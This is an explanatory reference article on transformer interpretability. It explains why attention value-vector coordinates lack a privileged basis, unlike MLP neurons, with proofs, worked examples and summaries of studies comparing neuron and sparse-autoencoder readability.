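# Attention value vectors and MLP neurons: is there a basis in which value vectors can be read?

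## What are value vectors, MLP neurons and a privileged basis?

A value vector is the short list of numbers that an attention head reads at one word of a text and passes on to another. Attention heads are parts of transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network carries out from its weights and internal activity. They often study a single entry of an internal vector by collecting the texts on which that entry is large and looking for what the texts have in common. They routinely do this with the entries inside MLP layers, which they call neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that it makes little sense to do this with the entries of a value vector, and that has been the standard view since.

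### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case. The model then applies alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each layer computes an output from the current vector at a token's position and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it.

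MLP layers work on each position separately, so the attention layers have to move information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, a head computes a weight $A_{i,j}$, the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights come from two further vectors, a query at the receiving position and a key at the source position: the head takes the dot product of each query with each key, and a softmax function turns the products into positive shares that add up to one. These shares make up the attention pattern, and they settle where information comes from. The value vectors settle what moves, in three steps:

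1. At each source position, the head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get the value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. In GPT-2 small this takes 768 numbers down to 64.
2. At each receiving position, the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to its attention, $r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$. The sum is the result vector, which some papers and software libraries call $z$. It also has 64 entries.
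3. The head multiplies the result vector by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to 768 entries, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a visualization tool for attention heads, describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tokenizer splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". If the head puts nearly all of its attention there, the result vector at "776" is close to a copy of the value vector of "1". The head multiplies this result vector by the output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at "776", which gives later layers access at that position to information about the previous token.

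There is no nonlinear function between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Once the attention pattern is given, the whole path from source to destination is linear, so the two matrices can be combined into one product, $W_O W_V$, called the OV matrix. In GPT-2 small it is 768 × 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything has to pass through the 64-dimensional value vector. The OV matrix alone determines what a head writes for whatever it reads, and the next section's proof that the value vector's individual entries are arbitrary follows from this fact.

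In this reference, a value coordinate is one entry of a head's value or result vector. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which proposes a modified transformer, uses the term "value channels", and other work calls the same entries "subvalues" or "attention neurons".

### The MLP layer and its neurons

An MLP layer also multiplies by two matrices, but with a nonlinear function between them. In the notation of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the output for an input $x$ is

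$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}.$$

The matrix $W_{in}$ maps the 768 entries of the input to 3,072 numbers, the function $\sigma$ acts on each of these separately, and $W_{out}$ maps the results back to 768 numbers. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. For $\sigma$, GPT-2 uses the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative numbers to nearly zero, with a smooth transition in between.

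An MLP neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers after the switch. Each neuron has a row of $W_{in}$, the pattern it responds to, and a column of $W_{out}$, the direction it writes in. The layer's output is the sum of the columns of $W_{out}$, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the offset. So a neuron can become more or less active, but it always pushes the residual stream along the same line.

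GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) gives the MLP width as 3,072, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives the head size as 64. The model therefore has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons and 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 value coordinates, or four neurons per coordinate. Larger models have far more neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with 80 layers and an MLP width of 28,672, so it has about 2.3 million neurons. Heads have grown much less, and value vectors still commonly have 64 or 128 entries.

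Two other uses of these words can mislead readers of the literature. One comes from Geva and colleagues (2021), who view the MLP as a memory in which a neuron's input weights are a "key" and its output weights are a "value vector". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) also uses the term this way. These value vectors are fixed weights, one for each MLP neuron, whereas an attention head's value vector is an activation that the head computes for each token.

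The other use concerns human values and is unrelated to $W_V$. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) study how language models express the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, among them benevolence and power. For each value, they average the residual stream over responses that express it and over responses that do not, and call the difference between the two averages a "value vector". Their "value neurons" are MLP neurons whose output directions contribute to this vector.

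### Bases, features and superposition

A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors. On a map, for example, a point's coordinates might be its distances east and north in kilometres. Turning the axes by 30 degrees gives every point two new coordinates but doesn't move the points or change the distances between them. The 64 entries of a value vector are likewise coordinates along 64 axes, and they are worth reading one by one only if those axes are special.

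Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. Their example is a sparse activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU therefore acts differently along its own axes than along other directions. This encourages a network to put a property of the input on an axis when it has to switch that property on and off without disturbing the rest.

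Without such a function, the axes can be interchangeable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a network. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though the embeddings' coordinates change. Such a space can still contain meaningful directions. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives a direction for gender, but there is no reason to expect that direction to line up with a coordinate axis.

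The 2021 definition covers only the architecture. Training could in principle favour some axes even where the architecture treats them all alike, and this report uses "privileged basis" for that case too.

A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models* considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third, which it acknowledges is slightly circular. The further assumption that features correspond to directions matters more for value vectors. Under this assumption, when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

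A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A model can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because an active feature makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two of them are seldom active at once.

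In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger language models may not show this geometry, and Elhage and colleagues are much less sure of it than of superposition itself.

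A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is the leading explanation for this in an MLP layer, since a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features. So a privileged basis does not guarantee readable neurons. *Toy Models* treats it as the minimal condition for it to make sense to ask whether an axis is readable, and usually reserves the word "neuron" for axes that meet this condition. In a space with no privileged basis, a coordinate can respond to several unrelated features simply because there is no reason to expect features to align with it. Superposition may occur there as well, because it requires only that features outnumber dimensions.

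A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. These directions can point anywhere, so the method needs no privileged basis. The dictionary can also hold more directions than the space has dimensions, so an SAE can in principle separate features in superposition.

### The 2021 position

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations are the only vectors in a transformer with privileged bases. They wrote that looking at the "neurons" of the residual stream, keys, queries or values "doesn't really make sense". The table below follows an appendix to their paper that covers the activations one at a time, and adds the sizes for GPT-2 small.

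| Activation | Entries per position in GPT-2 small | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Token, as a vector with a single 1 | 50,257 | yes |
| Attention pattern of one head | up to 1,024 | yes |
| MLP activation | 3,072 | yes |
| Logits (scores for the next token) | 50,257 | yes |
| Residual stream | 768 | no |
| Query, key, value and result vectors of one head | 64 each | no |
| Output of one head or one MLP layer | 768 | no |

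The appendix includes the logits, which the main text's list of three omits, but the discrepancy is harmless. Each logit belongs to one vocabulary item and each entry of an attention pattern belongs to one source token, so we know what each axis means without studying the model. MLP activations are the only privileged entry in the table whose axes have no such label. They are privileged because of the nonlinearity, and how often their axes are readable in practice is an empirical question.

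Elhage and colleagues ruled out only treating the given coordinates of value vectors as natural units. They did not claim that value vectors can't be studied, and they pointed to the large body of work on word embeddings, which also lack a privileged basis.

### The value vector as a bottleneck

In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues also expected bottleneck activations to be unusually hard to interpret, for a separate reason. A bottleneck activation is a lower-dimensional stage between two higher-dimensional ones, such as the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons communicate with later layers through the stream.

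A value vector is a bottleneck between the residual streams at two positions. Each residual stream has 768 dimensions, but whatever a head moves from one to the other has to fit in the value vector's 64, so a single head can carry at most 64 independent quantities. The model sometimes gets around this limit by using a second head with the same attention pattern.

This difficulty is of a different kind from the lack of a privileged basis. If arbitrary axes were the only problem, a rotation might reveal 64 axes that each have a meaning. But if a head packs several hundred sparse features into its 64 dimensions, no set of 64 axes can give each feature its own, and separating the features requires an overcomplete dictionary like the one an SAE learns.

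It is less clear how short of dimensions a typical head is. Elhage and colleagues also remark that heads are in some sense large, and that 64 dimensions are unwieldy for a small task such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first person. A head with such a small task might use only a few of its dimensions and need no superposition.

### What a preferred basis would offer

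Researchers mostly study an attention head as a whole, by looking at which tokens it attends to. A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 directions, while an MLP neuron writes along one. Luger and colleagues give this high rank as one reason heads are harder to visualize than neurons. A head also combines two circuits, one that determines where it attends and one that determines what it moves, and it acts across a full context window.

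The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a year shows the difficulty. Earlier work had studied how it attends from one line break to the previous one to help compute the width of a line. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". To check whether the three behaviours differ inside the head, and not just in the tokens involved, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, though they regard the method as a way to generate hypotheses, not to test them.

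They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. It has enough output directions to write each behaviour along a different one, so later layers can distinguish the behaviours using this head's output alone. An MLP neuron has only one output direction, so when it has several meanings, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

If value coordinates had meanings, a researcher could study such a head one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate reads with a row of $W_V$ and writes with a column of $W_O$, so it resembles a neuron with attention-weighted averaging instead of a nonlinearity. The researcher could collect the texts on which coordinate 17 is large and check whether it carries years, word fragments or line breaks. In GPT-2 small, researchers could then apply the methods they already use on its 36,864 neurons to its 9,216 value coordinates.

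Some heads might be hard to read even in a well-chosen basis. Luger and colleagues looked at another head of the same model, which helps to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, and found one continuous cloud instead of the clusters they saw in the first head. Their best guess is that this head does a single job that needs many dimensions at once. If so, any single coordinate would show only part of that job.

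## Why does the architecture leave value coordinates arbitrary?

A head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product, the OV matrix, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. We can therefore edit these two matrices in a trained model so that every value coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, without changing any of the model's next-token probabilities.

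### The proof

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$ and one head of GPT-2 small. Replace $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$, and leave everything else alone. The head's three steps then go as follows:

1. The value vector at position $j$ becomes $v'_j = M W_V x_j = M v_j$.
2. The attention weights stay the same, since they depend only on queries and keys. The result vector becomes $r'_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} M v_j = M \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j = M r_i$.
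3. The head writes $W_O M^{-1} M r_i = W_O r_i$, which is what it wrote before.

The second step works because an attention weight is a single number that multiplies all 64 entries of a value vector. Attention therefore adds entry 17 of one token's value vector only to entry 17 of another's. The matrix $M$ mixes the entries within each token and never combines tokens, so the two operations can be applied in either order. Elhage and colleagues write this as $A \otimes W_O W_V$, where $A$ acts across positions and $W_O W_V$ acts on the vector at each position. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the same result as a lemma and concludes that the attention output can identify only the product $W_O W_V$.

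As a small example, suppose a head has two value dimensions and the identity as its output matrix. Its value vectors are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ at one token and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ at another, and it attends to the tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25. We take $M$ to be a rotation by 45 degrees.

| | Original head | Edited head |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector of token 1 | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Value vector of token 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) |
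| Result vector | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.354, 0.707) |
| Output | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The original and edited heads compute the same function. In the original head, the first coordinate responds to token 1 and the second to token 2, so a researcher could label them easily. In the edited head, the second coordinate is 0.707 for both tokens, so a researcher can't use it to tell which token the head read.

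$M$ doesn't have to be a rotation. For example, the matrix that adds the second coordinate to the first leaves $v_1$ at (1, 0) and moves $v_2$ to (1, 1). The result vector is now (1, 0.25), and subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives (0.75, 0.25) again. The angle between the two value vectors has changed from 90 to 45 degrees, so the function doesn't fix the angles between value vectors either. Cosine similarity between value vectors therefore depends partly on the choice of $M$. Comparing the vectors $W_O v_j$ avoids this, because the edit doesn't change them.

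We can also count the degrees of freedom. The two matrices of a head in GPT-2 small have 98,304 entries in total, but specifying a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64 takes only 94,208 numbers. The difference is 4,096, the number of entries in $M$.

### Why the same edit fails in an MLP layer

An MLP layer also has a matrix on either side of its hidden activations, but it applies an activation function between the two matrices. In the earlier ReLU example, the same rotation turned the pre-activation (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), and the layer gave (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

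A different output matrix can't fix this. Suppose some matrix $N$, applied after ReLU in the edited layer, always gave the same result as the plain layer. For the pre-activation (1, −1), $N$ must send (1.41, 0) to (1, 0), and for (1, 1), it must send (0, 1.41) to (1, 1). These two conditions determine $N$ completely. For the pre-activation (1, 0), the edited layer has (0.707, 0.707) after ReLU, which $N$ sends to (1, 0.5), but the plain layer gives (1, 0).

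An edit $M$ is harmless only if some $N$ satisfies $\sigma(Mz) = N\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) calls the set of all such $M$ the intertwiner group of the activation function. For ReLU, this group consists of the matrices that reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). Tripling a neuron's input weights triples its activation, and dividing its output weights by three cancels the change. A negative factor fails because it would swap the inputs that ReLU passes with those it blocks.

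*Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same general form, a reordering combined with a rescaling, for GELU and the sigmoid function. However, GELU allows only the reordering. Doubling the pre-activation from 1 to 2 raises GELU from 0.84 to 1.95, which is more than double, and no fixed factor on the output compensates for the doubling at every input. GPT-2 uses GELU, so only the order of its neurons is arbitrary.

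Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\big(\sigma(W_{gate}x) \odot W_{up}x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The branch through $W_{up}$ is linear, so we can multiply one of its rows by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of $W_{out}$ by the same number without changing the MLP's output. The number may be negative, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary even though its axis isn't.

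*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries, including those of radial activation functions, which multiply the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating it before or after applying the function gives the same result. A radial function therefore gives the coordinates no preferred axes, even though it is nonlinear. An ordinary MLP has a privileged basis because its activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Attention also contains a nonlinear function, the softmax, but it acts on scores for positions in the text, so it doesn't give the value coordinates preferred axes either.

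| Hidden activation | Edits that change no output | What the function fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector of one head | any invertible matrix | no axes |
| Radial activation | rotations and reflections | lengths and angles, but no axes |
| Gated MLP | reordering; nonzero rescaling of the linear branch | axes |
| ReLU | reordering; positive rescaling | axes and signs |
| Tanh | reordering; sign flips | axes and scales |
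| GELU | reordering | axes, signs and scales |

Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the intertwiner group may justify the common practice of interpreting individual neurons in ReLU networks rather than arbitrary combinations of them.

Engineers run into the same difference when they quantize models, that is, store their numbers with fewer bits. Quantization works badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, so some methods first rotate the activations to spread the large values out. For value vectors, this adds no computation at run time. *FPTQuant* (2025) merges an invertible matrix for each value head into the weights on either side, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) does the same with rotations. For the hidden activations of an MLP, *GaugeQuant* can merge only the inverse rotation, which goes into the output matrix. The rotation itself has to come after the activation function,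 so the model must compute it on every run.

### Biases, rotary encoding and grouped queries

The three-step proof leaves out some details of real models. GPT-2, for example, adds a constant bias $b_V$ to every value vector, so the edit must also replace $b_V$ with $M b_V$. With that change, the proof still holds. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) writes out the replacement for rotations.

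If the layer has an output bias, the zero point of each value coordinate is also arbitrary. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so adding the same vector $c$ to every value vector shifts the result vector by $c$ and the head's output by $W_O c$. Subtracting $W_O c$ from the layer's output bias cancels this shift. A value coordinate of zero therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas zero is the point where a ReLU neuron switches off.

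Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before $W_V$ is applied, so it doesn't affect the argument. Older models add a position vector to the network's input, which changes the input to the heads but not how they process it. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. These rotations are applied between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and most invertible matrices don't commute with them.

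*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which edits to the weights leave attention's output unchanged. For queries and keys, an edit may only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates together, which leaves 64 free numbers out of 4,096 in a 64-dimensional head. The architecture therefore gives queries and keys preferred planes, but no preferred axes within a plane. The value and output matrices are still multiplied together directly, and the paper finds that any invertible change of basis between them is still allowed.

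Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head in a group still has its own queries, attention pattern and output matrix. If we apply $M$ to the shared value matrix, we have to apply $M^{-1}$ to the output matrix of every head in the group to keep the layer's function unchanged. A layer with 32 heads and eight sets of values therefore lets us choose eight such matrices $M$ freely, instead of 32. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that no other small changes to the value and output weights preserve the function, provided that the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. Because the heads in a group share values, coordinate 17 carries the same quantity for all of them, but that quantity is still arbitrary.

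### The split into heads

Software stacks the result vectors of a layer's heads into one long vector, which in GPT-2 small has 12 × 64 = 768 entries. $M$ can mix entries only within a head's block of 64, because each head has its own attention pattern.

Suppose one head attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and another attends to them with weights 0.25 and 0.75. A value coordinate is 1 at the first token and 0 at the second. The first head outputs 0.75 for this coordinate, but if we moved the coordinate to the second head, the output would be 0.25. Multiplying by three would correct this case, but the attention weights differ from text to text, so no fixed output matrix can correct every case.

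Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved this for attention without rotary encoding in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*. They assume that the query-key and OV matrices have the maximum rank the head size allows, and that no two heads in a layer have the same query-key matrix. Randomly initialized weights almost always satisfy these conditions. Two attention layers then compute the same function only if we can turn one into the other by reordering the heads and applying invertible matrices inside each head, one to the values and outputs and another to the queries and keys.

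*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that these two kinds of freedom differ. Reordering is discrete, since two heads can swap places but can't be gradually mixed. In this respect, attention heads are like the neurons of an MLP layer. The architecture makes each head a distinct unit but doesn't favor any basis for the 64 dimensions inside it.

The exception is a pair of heads that always attend in the same way, like the pairs that models sometimes use to carry more than 64 quantities. They act as one head with 128 value dimensions, and $M$ can mix all 128. If their attention patterns match only approximately, mixing the two heads changes the output only slightly, so the heads are less separate in practice than in the theorem.

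### Heads with a single value dimension

When a head has only one value dimension, $M$ is a single nonzero number, so it can change the scale and sign of the value coordinate but cannot mix it with another coordinate. Such a head reads along one direction and writes along one direction, as an MLP neuron does, and its axis is as well defined as that of a neuron in a gated MLP.

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, showed that the resemblance can be exact. They build an MLP neuron out of a one-dimensional head, using the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and looks much like GELU. They add an extra "bias token" to the text and allow each token to attend only to itself and to this bias token. The head then computes the neuron as follows:

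1. It reads the neuron's pre-activation $z$ as the value at the token itself, and reads 0 at the bias token.
2. It gives the token itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-z$. The softmax turns these scores into the weights $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and $1/(1 + e^{z})$.
3. It adds up the values with these weights, which gives $z/(1 + e^{-z})$, the SiLU of $z$. It writes this number along the neuron's output direction.

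If $z$ is 2, the token gives itself a weight of 0.88 and the result is 1.76. If $z$ is −2, the weight is 0.12 and the result is −0.24. The same direction in the residual stream supplies both the value and the query, so the value determines its own weight. A rescaled SiLU approximates GELU with an error of at most about 0.02, so the construction also approximates GPT-2's neurons, which use GELU.

Huben and Morris don't offer this as a practical design. It would add 49,152 heads to each layer of GPT-3, which has 96 heads per layer. The required attention patterns are also unusual, and a head would need extremely large weights to produce them without a special mask.

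The construction helps show where the arbitrariness comes from. Each neuron in an MLP layer in effect has its own attention pattern, while the 64 value coordinates in an ordinary head share one. Because that pattern treats the coordinates alike, $M$ can mix them freely. Splitting the head into 64 one-dimensional heads with the same pattern would change nothing, and $M$ could still mix them. If each head had its own pattern, $M$ could only rescale each coordinate separately. An architecture could also break the symmetry by keeping the shared pattern and passing each value coordinate through its own gate or sparse activation function.

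### What the proof leaves open

The edit moves the meaningful directions in value space but doesn't destroy them. A linear probe, which reads a property by taking the dot product of an activation with a fixed vector $u$, gives the same readings after the edit if we replace $u$ with $(M^{-1})^{\top} u$. If the value vectors spanned only 10 of their 64 dimensions before the edit, they still span 10 afterwards. But a claim about a single coordinate, such as that coordinate 17 responds to French, may no longer be true. Since the edit doesn't change the function the head computes, something other than that function would have to put the French feature on that axis.

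Training could be such a cause, because the proof compares finished models and doesn't cover how they were trained. Nguyen and Montúfar study gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. They show that gradient flow conserves every entry of a symmetric matrix for each set of values. For an ordinary head, this matrix is $W_V W_V^{\top} - W_O^{\top} W_O$. A 64-dimensional head has 2,080 such conserved numbers, while its value and output weights can change in 4,096 independent directions without changing its function. The difference of 2,016 is the number of independent rotations in 64 dimensions.

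If $M$ stretches the value space, the stretched copy of a head usually starts with different conserved quantities, so it can't follow the same course of training as the original. If $M$ only rotates the space, the copy remains an exact rotation of the original throughout training. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't favor one set of perpendicular axes over another unless the starting weights already do. Optimizers that keep separate statistics for each weight, such as Adam, can favor particular axes even when the starting weights don't.

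Separate training runs do end up with different coordinates. Tran, Bui and colleagues took six-layer image and text models and retrained a freshly initialized first attention layer several times, with the other layers frozen. They interpolated between the weights of pairs of these models and measured how much the loss rose along the path. When they only matched up the heads, 62 to 91 per cent of the original rise remained, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. When they also allowed a rotation inside each head, for queries and keys as well as for values, 10 to 16 per cent remained.

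This experiment can't show whether the axes are arbitrary in trained models. Such an alignment can reorder the coordinates, so the result would look the same if every run found the same 64 meaningful axes in a different order.

Axes can also matter in a trained model even though the function gives them no special role. The residual stream has a similar freedom in its choice of basis, yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few of its coordinates take on extremely large values in trained models. Rotating a trained model's residual stream barely changed its loss, and they came to suspect that the Adam optimizer causes the large values.

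## How readable are MLP neurons?

The architecture gives MLP neurons the fixed axes that value coordinates lack, so their readability indicates how much a privileged basis helps in practice. If most neurons were unreadable, it would matter little that the axes of value space are arbitrary. After 2021 many researchers turned from single neurons to learned dictionaries, but two studies from 2026 found that neurons do much better than earlier comparisons had suggested.

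### Why features should line up with neurons

An activation function such as ReLU is useful for removing weak evidence. Suppose a layer has one neuron for French and one for legal text, and each subtracts a threshold of 0.3 before applying ReLU. A legal text with a stray French word might give these neurons the inputs (0.2, 1). The layer turns these into (0, 0.7), so the weak evidence of French disappears.

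Now suppose the network spreads both features evenly over the two neurons, which is a rotation by 45 degrees. The same text gives (0.85, 0.57), and both numbers are above the threshold. Subtracting 0.3 from each and rotating back still leaves a French component of 0.2. The rotated layer can't remove weak evidence of French while legal text is strongly present, because the threshold applies to each neuron and neither neuron represents French alone. This favors giving a feature its own neuron when the network has to filter it this way.

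Superposition makes neurons harder to read when there are more features than neurons. Suppose French text activates only the first of two neurons, legal text only the second, and computer code both. Later layers can still detect French by subtracting the second neuron from the first, legal text by subtracting the first from the second, and code by checking whether the sum exceeds one. The scheme fails on French legal texts, which look like code. But if French and legal texts each make up one per cent of the data and occur independently, this happens once in 10,000 texts, and in return the network can represent a third feature.

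Both neurons are now polysemantic. The texts that activate the first one include both French and code. The axes still matter, since each feature uses a definite set of neurons, but none of the three features can be read reliably from one neuron.

### From neurons to learned dictionaries

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers without MLP layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers", which they called a major weakness of their work. They found MLP layers harder to understand than attention heads, even though MLP layers have a privileged basis. They could study heads through attention patterns and OV matrices, without reading individual value coordinates.

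Two projects from 2023 shaped later work. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model describe each neuron, then scored each description by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer of 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, which they found easier to interpret than the neurons.

Templeton and colleagues then applied dictionary learning to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024). They trained SAEs on the residual stream and, for each feature, looked for the MLP neuron whose activation correlated best with it. For 82 per cent of the features, this correlation was 0.3 or less. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons they inspected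 typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

The low correlations are weaker evidence that neurons are unreadable than they seem. A residual stream feature can combine the outputs of attention heads and of many neurons in several layers, so we wouldn't expect one neuron to match it even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The comparison of random samples is more direct evidence about readability, and the neurons clearly did worse in it.

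### Neurons against other sets of directions

SAE features are a demanding comparison, because training selects them for sparsity. A more basic test is whether neurons do better than directions that nobody has optimized. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, a master's thesis at MIT, ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 medium with six sets of directions:

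- the directions that the MLP's neurons read from, which are the rows of $W_{in}$
- the directions that they write in, which are the columns of $W_{out}$
- the singular vectors of each of these two matrices, which are the perpendicular directions that the matrix carries most strongly
- the coordinate axes of the residual stream
- the singular vectors of the internal activations themselves, collected over many inputs

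Kearney labelled words in the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts, for concepts such as "plural noun" or "repeated token". For each concept, Kearney used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, matched for token and position where possible. Kearney took the dot product of the model's activations with every direction in a set, chose the best cut-off for each direction on half of the examples, and measured the best direction's accuracy on the other half. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

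The table gives some of the accuracies for the residual stream just after attention in layer 6, where the MLP reads from it.

| Concept | Read directions | Write directions | Residual stream axes | Singular vectors of $W_{in}$ | Singular vectors of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 89% | 79% | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| Past tense verb | 92% | 90% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Plural noun | 91% | 91% | 72% | 67% | 68% |
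| In a noun phrase | 85% | 68% | 69% | 63% | 63% |
| Third-to-last token of a sentence | 63% | 62% | 62% | 64% | 62% |

The read directions did best for most concepts, which Kearney took as support for the theoretical argument for a privileged basis. The write directions usually came second. This surprised Kearney because no activation function follows $W_{out}$, but the symmetry argument implies that the architecture fixes each neuron's write direction as firmly as its read direction. Kearney also found that many neurons write along nearly the same line as they read, so they strengthen or erase what is already in the residual stream.

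The two sets of neuron directions may score higher partly because they are larger. An MLP layer in GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so these sets contain four times as many candidates as the others, and the best of a larger number of candidates tends to score higher. None of the six sets consisted of random directions. A random set as large as the neuron sets would have shown how much of their advantage comes from size alone.

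The six sets didn't include directions from attention heads either, such as the rows of $W_V$ or the columns of $W_O$, so the thesis doesn't show whether value coordinates would have done as well as neurons. Kearney did measure the outputs of attention layers, and some of these were informative. In layer 5, the best MLP read direction identified repeated tokens from the attention output alone with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the best residual stream axis.

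### Circuits made of neurons

A direction can correlate with a concept without affecting what the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares bases by how few units are needed to reproduce a behaviour.

Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons had often used the wrong vector as the neuron baseline. Researchers had treated the entries of the MLP's output, after $W_{out}$, as neurons, although this output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations before $W_{out}$ instead. The output is a linear function of these activations, so the two vectors have the same effect on the rest of the model and differ mainly in their choice of axes.

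Their main test uses subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The test runs as follows:

1. For each unit, estimate how much its activation contributes to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. The estimate uses 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject.
2. Keep the units with the largest contributions as the circuit, and fix all other units of the same kind at their average activations.
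3. Check on 40 new pairs whether the model still prefers the right verb form. Then average out the circuit and keep the rest, to check whether the preference disappears.

With integrated gradients, a standard way to estimate contributions, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which holds the attention weights and some other nonlinear parts of the model constant while computing gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE features.

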